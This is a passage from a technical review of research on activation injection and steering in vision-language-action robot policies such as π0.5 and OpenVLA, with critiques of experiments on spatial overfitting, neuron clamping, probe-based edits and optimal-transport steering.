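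Whatever the two latents have in common cancels out, so the edit uses a single direction, whose strength changes gradually from +1 to −1. Halfway through, its strength is zero and π0 runs on the written instruction alone. That is probably one reason success fell to 25% when Li blanked out the instruction.

With the instruction in place, blending raised π0's success rate on the 20 tasks from 9% to 83%. Without any edit, the success rates were 21% for UniVLA, another open VLA, 15% for π0-FAST and 1% for OpenVLA-OFT.

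Li concludes that π0 has learned separate skills that it can't combine unaided. But a simpler method achieves most of the same gain without editing the hidden states. When Li gave π0 the first task's instruction and switched to the second task's after λ/2 steps, π0 succeeded 69% of the time. So most of the gain comes from knowing how to split the task in two, which Li supplied by choosing the source tasks. Switching instructions worked much less well for other models (35% for π0-FAST, 2% for UniVLA and 0% for OpenVLA-OFT), so π0's skills may be unusually easy to combine.

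### When an object's name means a place

The skills may also depend less on objects than their names suggest. In four of the 20 tasks, Li brought in objects from another suite. For "put the orange juice on the stove", the juice stood where the wine bottle had been in training, and the bottle stood where the cream cheese had been. Li then steered π0 with the latents and word embeddings of the task that moves the wine bottle, and the arm picked up the juice rather than the bottle. In another of these tasks, a basket stood where the stove had been, and latents for placing things on the stove made the arm drop its object in the basket. π0 succeeded in 85% of attempts at these four tasks.

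A weakness of this test is that the wine-bottle latent may encode the bottle's location. The instruction's tokens can attend to the image, and the bottle was in nearly the same place in every demonstration used to compute the latent. If the latent does encode that location, the edit itself sent the arm there.

Li's other tests avoid the problem because they use ordinary instructions and no edits. When Li moved the targets in the Object suite away from their two usual positions, π0, π0-FAST, OpenVLA-OFT and UniVLA all scored 0%. The gripper went to the target's original position, picked up whatever was there and put it in the basket. With the objects in their usual positions, naming the wrong object in the instruction did little harm. The four models succeeded 86% to 99% of the time with two instructions, one for each position.

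Li calls this spatial overfitting. In these policies, "cream cheese" means roughly "whatever stands where the cream cheese stood in training". The policies still respond to the scene, since π0.5's arm tracked the shifted objects in the tests by Chen and colleagues. The name seems to select a region of the table, and the policy then uses camera images to guide the gripper to whatever is there.

### Replaying a whole task

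*Not All Features Are Created Equal* goes much further than adding an average. The researchers recorded a model's hidden states during a successful attempt at task A. They then ran the model in task B's scene with task B's instruction, and at every time step t overwrote its hidden states with the recorded ones:

H(B, t, ℓ) ← H(A, t, ℓ) for each chosen layer ℓ

Inserting one task's hidden states into another is called activation injection. The main experiment on π0.5 overwrote the hidden states in the last two of the action expert's 18 layers, at all 50 positions of the action chunk.

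To measure which task the robot then performed, the researchers compared each action aₜ of the injected run with the actions from normal runs of A and B:

Δₜ = cos(aₜ, aₜᴬ) − cos(aₜ, aₜᴮ)

If aₜ has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with task A's action and 0.3 with task B's, Δₜ is 0.6 and the step counts for A. If the similarities are 0.62 and 0.60, Δₜ is 0.02, which is within the tie band of ±0.05, so the step is left out. The override rate is the share of the remaining steps that count for A.

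| Model | Episodes | Success at task B | Override rate | Override rate, ties included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 2.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 5.0% | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 0.0% | 99.8% | 39.5% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 0.0% | 57.0% | not reported |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 0.0% | 52.1% | 52.1% |
| ACT | 10 | 70.0% | 0.0% | not reported |

The tie band removes only 0.3% of the steps for π0.5, but 60% for X-VLA, a model of about a billion parameters. X-VLA's rate of 99.8% therefore applies only to the remaining 40% of its steps.

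The lower figures for SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5 are not clear evidence that either model is more robust than π0.5. SmolVLA's 52.1% is the average of two experiments, one injecting into its action expert (78.6%) and the other into its backbone (25.6%). The injection was also weaker in SmolVLA because it replaced only what each feed-forward block adds to the residual stream. GR00T N1.5's 57.0% averages 85.6% on the Goal suite, 52.2% on Object and 33.3% on Long. GR00T N1.5's rate with ties included was only 6.7% when judged by the direction the hand moved instead of the full action vector.

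ACT, a small policy that takes no language input, was meant as a control. But the injection left its actions bit-for-bit identical, so its 0% result comes from an edit that had no effect.

The override rate is also a fairly loose measure of whether the arm repeats task A's path. Shuffling the recorded steps before injecting them into π0.5 lowered the rate only from 100% to 87%. By a stricter measure, which compares the hand's entire path, the injected run was closer to A in 91% of Goal episodes and 86% of Spatial ones.

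Disrupting the policy is not enough to make it do task A. Random vectors of the same size, injected into the same layers, cut success at task B from 95% to 30% in the Goal suite and from 92% to 0% in the Object suite. But their override rate was 45.5% over 200 episodes, where chance is 50%.

The researchers repeated the experiment on a UR10e, an industrial robot arm, using a π0.5 model fine-tuned on 335 demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks. When the instruction was to put a plush toy in a bowl, injecting hidden states from the block-stacking task made the arm stack the blocks in 26 of 26 trials. The reverse injection worked in 18 of 26 trials. In the other eight, the arm reached for the toy but failed to grasp it. The arm did the other task in none of 49 trials without injection and in one of 48 trials with random vectors injected.

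They then moved the recorded task's object by 10 to 15 cm. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the object's recorded position and closed its gripper on nothing. When two blocks were swapped, it stacked them smoothly but in the wrong colour order. The paper concludes that fine-tuned VLAs learn "coordinate-bound motor programs", meaning movements tied to absolute positions in the workspace.

### Could the arm have done anything else?

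The 50 out of 50 result is less impressive than it looks because the injection leaves π0.5 almost no way to respond to the scene. The reason is in the paper's appendix.

An action chunk in π0.5 is the starting noise ε plus ten predicted changes, v₁ to v₁₀, each scaled by a step size δ. The model computes each change from the expert's last layer, and nothing after that layer looks at the cameras. Overwriting the last layer with task A's states therefore fixes all ten changes at the values they had in task A:

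- recorded run: a(A) = ε(A) + δ·(v₁ + … + v₁₀)
- injected run: a = ε(B) + δ·(v₁ + … + v₁₀) = a(A) + ε(B) − ε(A)

If both runs start from the same noise, the injected action exactly equals the recorded one, as the researchers confirmed in simulation. They reused the noise in the UR10e trials, so the arm was replaying task A's recorded motor commands for as long as the injection lasted. Under the same injection, even a policy that understood objects perfectly would have closed its gripper on empty air just as often.

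The replay was imperfect in the main simulation runs because they used different noise. In two test draws with fresh noise, the resulting action differed from the recorded one by 2.18 and 3.73, compared with the recorded action's size of 1.03. But this error is unrelated to the scene, so it can't be used to test whether the policy has information about where the objects are.

The controls do not rule out replay. A random vector isn't a recording of anything, so it would fail under replay too. The researchers also fine-tuned π0.5 on 168, 512 and 1,693 demonstrations and got an override in 54 of 54 episodes each time. They infer that coordinate binding does not depend on the amount of data, but replay would produce the same overrides with any amount.

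Partial injection looks more promising because it leaves some of the live state in place. The researchers blended the two as (1 − α)·h_live + α·h_source, with 35 episodes at each strength:

| α | Episodes that followed task A | Success at task B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 97% |
| 0.25 | 4 | 54% |
| 0.5 | 34 | 9% |
| 0.75 | 35 | 14% |
| 1 | 35 | 11% |

The model already performs task A at an even blend (α = 0.5), but the blending happens at two consecutive layers. If the second layer mostly passes on what it receives, the source makes up about 1 − (1 − α)² of the final state, or 44% at α = 0.25 and 75% at α = 0.5. The switch to task A would then occur about where a simple average of two recordings predicts, so it wouldn't imply that the recorded movement is the stronger one.

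In the most informative trials, the researchers injected nothing. They gave the UR10e policy the recorded task's instruction and moved the object, and the arm went to the object's new position. This result counts against coordinate binding in the policy's normal operation, at least for shifts of 10 to 15 cm, and the researchers themselves attribute the coordinate locking to the injected program. The injection trials do show that anyone who can write to these layers can redirect the robot without retraining it. Li's unedited tests are much better evidence for the claim that VLAs confuse objects with places.

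### Goals in the backbone, movements in the expert

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* also proposes that the backbone selects the goal and the action expert generates the movement. Part of the evidence comes from probes. In π0.5, a classifier identified the goal with 76.4% accuracy from the backbone and 62.6% from the expert. In SmolVLA, a probe for the state of the scene reached 0.58 of an oracle's R² in the expert and 0.13 in the backbone.

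Both comparisons show a difference in the expected direction, but they come from different models. The first also overstates the backbone's advantage because it compares the backbone's best layer with the expert's last layer. The expert's best layer reached 66.4% and the backbone's last layer reached 68.9%, so a like-for-like gap is between six and ten points.

The expert also does not necessarily use the goal information that a probe finds in it. The researchers picked the 20 of the 1,024 numbers in the expert's last hidden state that best separate the tasks, and copied only those from task A into task B. The robot still completed task B every time in three of five task pairs. When they copied all 1,024 numbers, it failed every time in four of the five.

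Edits to the backbone make a stronger case. The researchers replaced the instruction with meaningless function words of the same length. Then they changed the backbone's hidden states at the instruction's positions, either by copying in the states from a run with the true instruction or by adding the average difference between the two kinds of run. The table gives success at the chosen task, with the better of these two edits for each model:

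| Model | Filler words | True instruction | Filler plus edit | Filler plus random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 8% | 93% | 91% | 4% |
| SmolVLA | 0% | 92% | 88% | 0% |
| X-VLA | 2% | 96% | 56% | 3% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 3% | 91% | 93% | 10% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 20% | 100% | 27% | 20% |

The edit restored the goal in four of the five models. The exception was OpenVLA-OFT, which has no separate action expert. In π0.5, even adding a single direction at every instruction position in layer 2 raised success to 75%, while edits taken from another task did not improve success on the chosen task.

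The replay objection is weak here because the action expert still works from live images and computes its own movement. The result agrees with Li's blank-prompt test, and the effective layers were similar too. The edits worked at layers 2 and 5 of π0.5's backbone but not at layers 9 and 13, while Li's blending, applied to one layer at a time, began to lose its effect after layer 6. Both findings are consistent with a backbone that reads the instruction in its early layers and then turns it into something else.

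However, the researchers recorded and tested each edit in the same scene, so their results can't distinguish a state that means "the wine bottle" from one that means "the place where the wine bottle stands". They also never tested an edit against a competing instruction, so it is unclear whether it could override one.

### Instructions that the model encodes and ignores

If a few early hidden states can restore a missing goal, the instruction plainly matters. Often, though, the robot can do without it. The researchers deleted the instruction altogether and measured success again:

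| Model | Object | Goal | Spatial | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 91% → 32% | 93% → 6% | 91% → 55% | 86% → 57% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% → 96% | 98% → 12% | 92% → 58% | not reported |
| X-VLA | 100% → 60% | 94% → 10% | 98% → 48% | 88% → 28% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93% → 70% | 97% → 0% | not reported | 83% → 67% |

All the models do worst in the Goal suite, because elsewhere they can often infer the task from the images alone.

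How much these models rely on the instruction depends on their training as well as the scene. The SmolVLA checkpoint for LIBERO failed all 500 attempts at Object tasks without an instruction. A SmolVLA checkpoint trained for MetaWorld, another simulated benchmark, succeeded 82% of the time on its easy tasks without the instruction and 85% with it.

Some of the wording seems to have no effect. When told not to do a task, π0.5 still did it in 29 of 30 attempts. Changing the object's name while keeping the scene fixed did not significantly change the final position of π0.5's gripper in any of three suites, although the 60 attempts in the Spatial suite were too few to rule out a difference.

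A linear probe on the late layers classified the kind of prompt each model had received with over 99% accuracy. The paper presents this as proof that the models encode the instruction and use it only when they can't work out the goal from the scene. The behavioural results support the claim about when the models use the instruction. The probe adds little evidence, since the categories included an empty string, a negated command and a remark about speed, and telling these apart requires no understanding of any of them.

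### Why changing a noun can redirect the arm

These results seem to conflict with *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains*. In that paper, patching the noun early in the backbone sent the arm to the newly named object wherever it stood in the current scene, so the policy could not have been treating "banana" as the name of a place.

The locations of the two edits explain part of the conflict between the results. The noun patch changes the backbone before it has combined the object's name with the layout, so later layers can still locate the object in the current images. Injection into the expert's last layers happens after that step and overwrites its result. π0.5 could therefore pass the noun-patch test and still appear bound to coordinates in the injection test.

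The training data is the most obvious explanation for the two remaining results, that Li's policies went to the old places without any edit and that object names had no effect on π0.5 in LIBERO. *RageVLA* points out that LIBERO's demonstrations tie an object's identity to its location. The noun patches, by contrast, used scenes from a DROID robot setup, and the π0.5 policies that the same study ran on a real arm had been fine-tuned on DROID's large and varied recordings.

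*Breaking Lock-In* (2026) describes the same failure more generally: a broadly trained VLA can lose the ability to apply its skills under new instructions after a small amount of further training. The paper separates concept lock-in from spatial lock-in, and treats both by limiting how far the visual encoder's weights drift and by contrasting prompts at run time. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* disputes the role of the visual encoder because its probes find the model's grounding intact, with over 99% decodable. But its 99% probe on π0.5 identifies the prompt and does not test whether the model can still locate an object that has moved, so drift in the visual encoder could still explain the failure.

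The variety of the data probably matters more than the amount. A tenth of LIBERO's demonstrations show the same few layouts as the full set. Chen and colleagues added more varied demonstrations, which helped π0.5 with swapped objects. *RageVLA* places every object and fixture at random during training and reports state-of-the-art results on LIBERO-PRO with only 0.21 billion parameters. It also paraphrases the instructions and moves tasks into other scenes, so the results can't be attributed to random placement alone.

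No one appears to have run the noun patch on both a LIBERO-trained and a DROID-trained π0.5 in the same rearranged scenes. If narrow fine-tuning is the explanation, the patch should send the LIBERO-trained model to where the banana was in training and the DROID-trained model to where the banana is now.

Narrow data is unlikely to be the full explanation, because changing the model helps even when the data stays the same. *Direct Action-Head Injection of A Grounded 3D Point* (2026) feeds the target's 3D position directly into the action module. When objects were moved, this raised success on LIBERO-PRO from 47.0% to 72.2% for π0.5 and from 28.1% to 60.2% for GR00T-N1.6, compared with versions trained on the same data. On new tasks, π0.5's success rose from 37.3% to 75.9%.

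*Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) reports a policy that averages 42% across the four suites with swapped positions, compared with 21% for π0.5. Its lead is far larger with changed instructions, where it scores 31% to 58% and π0.5 scores 1% or 2%. However, Chen and colleagues measured 11% to 53% for π0.5 after repairing the benchmark, so the baseline figures, which come from another paper, may reflect the old fault.

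The 3D-point result suggests that π0.5's expert can do more than replay trained positions, because it can often reach a location it is given. LIBERO training seems to damage the earlier step of working out where the object is now from its name and the image.

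## Changing speed, height and direction by editing activations

Injecting a whole recorded state makes the robot do a different task. Smaller edits are meant to change how the robot does the same task, for example by slowing the arm or lifting an object higher. Such an edit works only if the motion changes as intended and the robot still finishes the task, but not every study checks both.

### Clamping neurons

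The word lists for feed-forward neurons suggest a simple method: find neurons whose top words concern speed and force them to be active. Häon and colleagues choose a set S of neurons and fix their activations at a number α, whatever the input:

f̃ᵢ(x) = α if i is in S, and fᵢ(x) otherwise

Clamping changes each neuron i in S from its activation fᵢ(x) to α, which adds the sum of (α − fᵢ(x))·wᵢ over S to the block's output, where wᵢ is neuron i's value vector. For example, clamping a "slow" neuron from 0.5 to 10 adds 9.5·wᵢ.

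They form the clusters in two ways. The first is to search the word lists by hand for a keyword. The second is to describe each of OpenVLA's roughly 352,000 value vectors by a weighted average of the embeddings of its top five tokens, group similar vectors, and pick the group whose centre is closest to a word such as "up". Neither way needs robot data, which is the method's main advantage, but this also means that the link between a cluster and a movement is untested until someone runs the robot.

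In simulation, they ran OpenVLA on LIBERO-Long with hand-picked clusters of 10 or 20 neurons and six values of α between 2 and 20, with ten attempts at each of the ten tasks per setting. The gripper travelled 27.73% farther on average with the "fast" clusters than with the "slow" ones, and 148.54% farther in the most extreme setting. All ten matched comparisons were statistically significant, but the standardized effect sizes ranged from −0.091 to 1.419, so in at least one setting the fast cluster apparently moved the gripper no farther than the slow one. The average also compares the clusters with each other, not with an unedited robot, so either could account for most of the difference. Distance travelled doesn't measure whether the robot completed its task.

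A second experiment took "up" clusters from the first half of the network, the second half or the whole network. The average displacement was 0.007 for early clusters, 0.086 for late ones and 0.098 for those from the whole network. These clusters contain different neurons, so the result concerns where useful "up" neurons are, not where a given edit works best. Häon and colleagues report displacement along y, whereas *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* measures height in the same simulator along z. If the axes are the same in both studies, the clusters labelled "up" moved the arm sideways.

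The team then tested π0-FAST on a UR5 robot arm. The model couldn't do the tasks without further training, so they fine-tuned one copy on 75 episodes of carrying a toy penguin to a basket at a low, medium or high height, and another on 120 episodes of carrying a toy seal to a plate at three speeds. The instructions never mentioned height or speed. For each edit they clamped six neurons at 10.

Over ten attempts per condition, the "low" cluster produced the lowest paths, while the "high" cluster produced paths much like those with no edit. Speed showed the same pattern, with the "slow" cluster producing the smallest predicted movements and the "fast" cluster resembling the baseline. At each step of the speed test, the researchers computed the predicted action for every condition but had the robot execute only the unedited one. Every condition therefore received the same camera images, which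 makes the predictions directly comparable, but the test can't show whether a slowed robot would have delivered the seal.

Häon and colleagues suggest that "high" and "fast" had no effect because the model's default was already high and fast. That is possible, but the training data contained as many low and medium episodes as high ones, so it isn't obvious why the model would default to the top of the range.

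### The smallest edit that changes a reading

Clamping applies an equally strong edit even when the arm is already slow. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* fits a linear probe to a quantity such as height or speed, sets an allowed range, and edits the hidden state only when the probe's reading falls outside that range.

Suppose the probe reads w·h + b and the nearest allowed value is y\*. The edit d has to satisfy w·(h + d) + b = y\*, or

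w·d = y\* − w·h − b

Any d can be split into a part along w and a part p perpendicular to it, so d = c·w + p. Since w·p = 0, p has no effect on the reading. It does make the edit larger, because |d|² = c²|w|² + |p|². The smallest edit therefore has p = 0, which leaves c|w|² = y\* − w·h − b and gives

d = (y\* − w·h − b)·w / |w|²

If w = (3, 4), b = 1 and h = (2, 1), the reading is 6 + 4 + 1 = 11. If the upper limit is 6, the edit is d = −5·(3, 4)/25 = (−0.6, −0.8), and the new state (1.4, 0.2) gives a reading of 4.2 + 0.8 + 1 = 6. This edit has length 1. Changing only the first coordinate would require an edit of length 1.67.

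The probe reads the average of the hidden states over all token positions, so the controller has to shift that average by d. It adds d to every position, which the paper proves gives the smallest total squared change. With two positions, adding d to both gives a total of 2|d|², compared with 4|d|² for adding 2d to just one.

The formula guarantees the probe's reading, but the arm responds only if later layers use the direction w. The researchers tested this by adding offsets of increasing size at one layer at a time. π0.5's predicted yaw and gripper commands changed smoothly with offset size. OpenVLA's gripper command changed less smoothly, and its yaw command showed no orderly pattern. The conference abstract of *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* describes OpenVLA's action features as poorly linearly separable, but the revised paper reports readable information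 in both kinds of model.

They then ran π0.5 on LIBERO's Spatial suite with the controller switched on, making ten attempts at each task for each method:

| Quantity | Limit | Was the limit kept? | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | Open, or closed | Almost always | Above 90% |
| Height | Below, or above, the starting height for 15 steps | Almost always | Modest drop |
| Speed | Below, or above, the training median for 25 steps | Reliably when slowing, less so when speeding up | Almost unchanged |

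At LIBERO's usual 20 steps a second, the limits on height and speed last about a second. They have to end at some point, because an arm that must stay above its starting height may never reach the bowl. The small drop in task success is therefore for a brief edit at the start of an attempt, and could be much larger if the edit stayed on throughout. The revised paper adds trials on a real DROID robot, where it reports that the edits also improved constraint satisfaction while retaining task performance. It estimates that the method adds about 1% more computation.

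Some of these quantities are easier to control without editing activations. An engineer can cap the arm's speed by scaling down the model's output commands, or hold the gripper open by overwriting its command. Editing hidden states is more useful for behaviour that can't be computed from a single command, such as which part of an object the robot grasps.

### Matching distributions instead of adding a vector

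A common method from language models needs no regression and simply adds the average difference between hidden states with and without some behaviour. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) used it on AwareVLN, a navigation model that either writes out its reasoning or goes straight to an action. Switching to a low-mounted fisheye camera cut the share of decisions with written reasoning to a quarter. Adding the average difference at one layer, at the first output token, raised the share again, though the edit only had to change which of two kinds of output the model produced. Strengths above 4 gave no further gain.

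Speed is harder to edit because an action expert outputs continuous commands. In *DiMaS*, Khayatan, Meziane and colleagues (2026) argue that slow and fast movements are easy to tell apart in the expert's hidden states, but that no fixed shift of those states turns one into the other.

A made-up example with two coordinates shows how that can happen. Suppose the fast states are (0, 0) and (10, 0), and the slow ones are (4, 4) and (6, 4). A horizontal line at height 2 separates them perfectly. The averages are (5, 0) and (5, 4), so the recipe adds (0, 4) to each fast state, which gives (0, 4) and (10, 4). A classifier using that line now labels both states slow, but each is 4 units from the nearest real slow state because the shift moved the group without changing its width. The later layers therefore receive vectors they have never processed.

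Khayatan and colleagues looked for this pattern in SmolVLA on the Object suite. A linear classifier distinguished the slowest quarter of movements from the fastest quarter almost perfectly in the late flow-matching steps, compared with at most 87% in the backbone. But when they shifted the fast states along the classifier's direction and plotted the result in two dimensions, the shifted group did not match the slow one. The near-perfect classification is less impressive because the expert's input in the late steps is already an almost finished action, and the speed can be read from that.

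Their method, DiMaS, learns where each state should go. To slow the robot down, it collects hidden states from ordinary attempts, labels each with the speed of the action it led to, and keeps the fastest quarter as the source and the slowest quarter as the target. It then solves an optimal transport problem, which pairs the two groups so as to minimize the total squared distance:

minimize Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ·|zᵢ − zⱼ′|²

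Here zᵢ is a source state, zⱼ′ is a target state, and Tᵢⱼ is the share of the total sent from i to j. In the example above, sending (0, 0) to (4, 4) and (10, 0) to (6, 4) gives squared distances that add up to 64. The crossed pairing gives 104, so the method would choose the first pairing.

At run time, a linear classifier first checks whether the movement is already slow. If it isn't, DiMaS finds the stored fast state P(h) nearest to the current state h, looks up where the plan sends it, and moves h part of the way there:

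h ← (1 − α)·h + α·T(P(h))

The default α is 0.5. The edit applies at the expert's second-to-last layer in all ten flow-matching steps. Computing the plan for one suite took about 85 minutes with about 3,500 states in each group. Using the plan adds at most about 6 milliseconds per robot step.

DiMaS, applied throughout each attempt, made both π0.5 and SmolVLA move slower or faster, largely without reducing success. But on the Long suite, slowing the robot reduced success from 96% to 90%. DiMaS could also increase or reduce π0.5's total vertical movement, but this reduced success more. On the Object suite, reducing vertical movement kept the gripper too low to lift objects into the basket.

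The linear baselines did poorly in the same tests. Trying to raise a quantity and trying to lower it often moved it in the same direction. One baseline was the minimal-norm formula that had worked on π0.5 in the earlier paper, but the two tests differ considerably. Khayatan and colleagues kept the edit available throughout the attempt, and in the backbone they applied it at every layer.

The paper's evidence against fixed directions in the action expert is also weaker than its conclusion suggests. Khayatan and colleagues tested the average-difference vector only in the backbone. In the expert, they tested the regression direction with the smallest shift that reached the target reading, and in their plot this shift barely moved the states. They also plotted much larger shifts but did not report how the robot behaved under them.

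Like activation injection, DiMaS uses recorded activations, which make up half of the edited state at α = 0.5. In the injection experiments, an even blend at the expert's last two layers made π0.5 perform the recorded task. DiMaS probably avoids this behavior because it starts from the stored state most similar to the current one and prefers short moves. If so, it should work less well when no stored state is similar.

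The transfer tests partly support this. A slowing map learned on one suite also slowed π0.5 on another, though on the Goal suite the change was not significant at the researchers' 1% threshold (p = 0.032). A map for speeding up had no clear effect when transferred to the Spatial or Goal suites (p = 0.494 and 0.567).

Slowing down worked better than speeding up for all three methods. Khayatan and colleagues point out that the arm naturally slows and descends before a successful grasp, so an edit in that direction strengthens something the policy already does. *Observing and Controlling Features* attributes the difference to a lack of fast demonstrations. Both explanations imply that steering mostly selects from movements the policy has learned.

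### When the quantity depends on the action

Arguments that worked for language models do not carry over directly to vision-language-action models, so *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* develops a replacement. A direction that represents "French" in a language model can mean the same thing in every sentence, but an edit that raises a robot's arm increases the height of a mug half a second later only if the gripper is holding the mug.

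Let x be the physical state, u an action chunk, F_u(x) the state after the robot has executed u, and ψ the quantity of interest, such as the mug's height. The paper says that ψ admits linear probing if

ψ(F_u(x)) = λ(x)·γ(u)

where λ(x) is the hidden state and the probe's weights γ(u) depend on the action chunk. An ordinary probe uses the same weights whatever the robot is about to do.

The weights come from the chunk's signature, a list of integrals that records what the robot does and in which order. The paper's example is a small vehicle with forward speed v, turning rate ω and heading θ, whose sideways position y changes at the rate θ·v. After a chunk, its sideways position is exactly

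y + θ·S₁ + S₂₁

The signature term S₁ = ∫v dt is the distance driven, and S₂₁ = ∫∫ω(t₁)·v(t₂) dt₁dt₂, taken over t₁ < t₂, measures driving that follows turning. If the vehicle starts with y = θ = 0, turns at rate 1 for one second and then drives at speed 1 for one second, S₂₁ is 1 and the vehicle ends up 1 unit to the side. If it drives first and then turns, S₂₁ is 0 and it doesn't move sideways. The signature supplies everything else, so the hidden state needs to supply only the numbers y, θ and 1.

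The first theorem generalizes this example. It assumes that commands enter the equations of motion linearly, that those equations and the quantities of interest can be written as power series, that the commands are bounded, and that the time horizon is short. Under these assumptions, for any finite list of quantities and any error tolerance, there is a finite vector λ(x) from which linear probes can predict every quantity to within that tolerance.

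The proof shows that such a vector exists, but not that training finds it. The construction can also be very large. If it keeps signature terms up to order N, the error is at most C·q^(N+1)/(1 − q), where C is a constant and q < 1 grows with the horizon and the size of the commands. With q = 0.5, the bound is 0.125·C for N = 3 and 0.002·C for N = 9. For a robot with seven commands, N = 3 requires 585 coordinates per quantity, and N = 9 requires more than 153 million. These are worst-case bounds, so a trained network may need far fewer coordinates. A more basic limitation is that the smoothness assumption does not cover contact, such as a gripper touching a mug, where forces change abruptly.

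The second theorem concerns steering. It assumes that the probe is exact and that the policy chooses chunk u with probability proportional to μ(u)·exp(λ·S(u)), where μ is a fixed base preference and S(u) the signature. Adding α times the probe's direction to λ then multiplies the probability of each chunk by exp(α·ψ(F_u(x))), up to normalization. Chunks that lead to a higher ψ become more likely. If J(α) is the average outcome, differentiating it gives

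dJ/dα = E[ψ²] − (E[ψ])² = Var[ψ]

The slope of the average against α is a variance, which can't be negative, so a stronger edit never lowers the average. Suppose a policy has two equally likely chunks, one that leaves a mug on the table and one that lifts it by 1 cm. At α = 0 the average height is 0.5 cm and the slope is 0.25. At α = 2 the average is 0.88 cm and the slope has fallen to about 0.10. No edit can raise the average above 1 cm, because steering only changes how often the policy uses the chunks it already has.

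The researchers first checked this on the vehicle, with 671 candidate chunks and a policy built to satisfy the assumptions (the "oracle" setting). The average sideways position rose from 0 to 0.134 at α = 4 and 0.255 at α = 8, and levelled off at 0.688 for very strong edits. The slope matched the variance almost exactly, which confirms the algebra but provides little evidence about trained robots.

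OpenVLA-OFT does not satisfy the assumptions because its action head maps each final hidden state to a single chunk, not to a probability distribution over chunks. The probe's direction is also in the space of signatures, so it can't be added to a hidden state. The researchers therefore computed a matrix Dφ that describes how the chunk's signature changes with the hidden state. They steered along Dφᵀλ_ψ, where λ_ψ contains the probe's weights on the signature in the current state. Moving the hidden state in this direction increases the predicted outcome fastest.

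The test used the task with two mugs, at 20 states for each of seven quantities. The table gives the median difference in outcome, in millimetres, between a strong positive and a strong negative edit. The edits were equally large for all directions, up to 4% of the hidden state's size.

| Quantity to increase | Simulator's own gradient | Probe and action head | Probe alone | Probe for the present value | Random |
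|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper height | +9.5 | +9.8 | +0.4 | −4.2 | +0.6 |
| White mug's height | +12.9 | +12.9 | +2.1 | −2.2 | −0.6 |
| Yellow mug's height | +11.6 | +11.2 | +5.5 | −2.1 | −1.0 |
| White mug's closeness to its plate | +12.3 | +11.9 | +7.6 | −11.3 | −1.8 |
| Yellow mug's closeness to its plate | +12.4 | +12.2 | +9.2 | +3.5 | −0.2 |
| Gripper's closeness to white mug | +9.0 | +8.9 | +5.3 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
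| Gripper's closeness to yellow mug | +9.4 | +9.3 | +1.7 | +2.9 | −0.4 |

The combined direction did about as well as the best direction found by trial in the simulator, and its effect grew steadily with the strength of the edit at 138 of the 140 states. The probe for the present value reads the white mug's height well, yet steering along its direction lowered the mug. The policy may be compensating by lifting the mug less when the hidden state indicates that it is already high, a possibility the researchers mention but did not test.

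Two choices in the experiment favoured the method. The researchers chose states where the candidate actions made the most difference to the quantity being steered, and they edited the last hidden state, after which only the action head remains. Changing the hidden state there is close to changing the action itself, with the probe serving as a learned model of what each action does. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the same directions would work in earlier layers of the backbone.

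They also steered over six consecutive chunks, 2.4 seconds in total, recomputing the direction for each one. The gripper ended 11.8 cm from the white mug without an edit, 9 cm away when steered towards it and 20 cm away when steered away from it. Steering towards the yellow mug left the gripper 24.1 cm from it instead of 26.9 cm, but the arm still went for the white mug first.

### Comparison with prompts and random edits

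Changing the instruction is simpler than editing activations. Häon and colleagues put "low" or "slow safe" in front of the usual instruction and found a weaker effect than from clamping activations. Khayatan and colleagues appended sentences such as "Do this slowly." and saw no consistent change.

These tests put prompting at a disadvantage. In the penguin data, every demonstration had the same instruction regardless of height, so fine-tuning did not teach the model to connect the word "low" with a low path. Clamping worked despite the same training data, which suggests that some of the word's meaning survived from pretraining in a form the prompt did not trigger. A policy trained on instructions that mention speed might respond well to them, but none of these studies tested one.

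Edits also need to be compared with random ones, because almost any disturbance changes a robot's motion somehow. Random edits had little effect in the two-mug experiment (a median of under 2 mm), and random vectors did not restore AwareVLN's reasoning. Häon and colleagues also found little difference between editing a random cluster of neurons and making no edit, but they used the same six random neurons throughout, and another set might have behaved differently.

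Khayatan and colleagues did not include a random edit among their baselines, so some of the slowing under DiMaS could come from disrupting the policy and making the arm hesitate. Disruption is a poor explanation for the cases where DiMaS made the arm faster, but DiMaS sped the arm up less reliably than it slowed it down.

### How edits fail

The most common failure is an edit that is too strong. With DiMaS, π0.5's success rate held steady until α reached about 0.5 and then fell, while SmolVLA's began to fall earlier. Moving a state all the way to its destination gives the best control of speed, but it also discards information about the current scene, because the destination was recorded at another moment, perhaps in another task.

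Editing the wrong layer can have the opposite of the intended effect. When Khayatan and colleagues tried to slow π0.5 by editing different layers of its action expert, edits at layers 15 to 17 slowed the arm, but edits at layers 3 to 9 sped it up. With the edit at layer 3, success on the Spatial suite fell to 76%, partly because a faster arm has less margin for error when it grasps.

In *Observing and Controlling Features*, by contrast, edits had more effect in early layers. But the edits had a fixed size and hidden states grow with depth, so each edit was a smaller fraction of the state in later layers. Comparing layers fairly requires scaling each edit to the size of the state. Even then, the best layer in a backbone may not correspond to the best layer in an action expert.

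Errors can also build up over a rollout. A slowed or raised arm soon reaches positions that are rare in the ordinary attempts the probe was trained on. If the probe's reading is wrong, the controller will keep correcting a nonexistent error or miss a real one. *Observing and Controlling Features* acknowledges that its method depends on the robot's inputs staying close to the probe's training data, and Ruiz and colleagues' position probes failed once the scenes changed.

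A direction may mean different things in different tasks. Häon and colleagues report that a vector associated with "up" in one context can behave differently in another, and that a cluster for "slow" may mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck". In the two-mug experiment, steering with the probe for a mug's current distance from its plate moved the white mug away from its plate and the yellow mug towards its own. That study recomputed the direction at every step, which accounts for changes in the robot's situation as long as the probe remains accurate.

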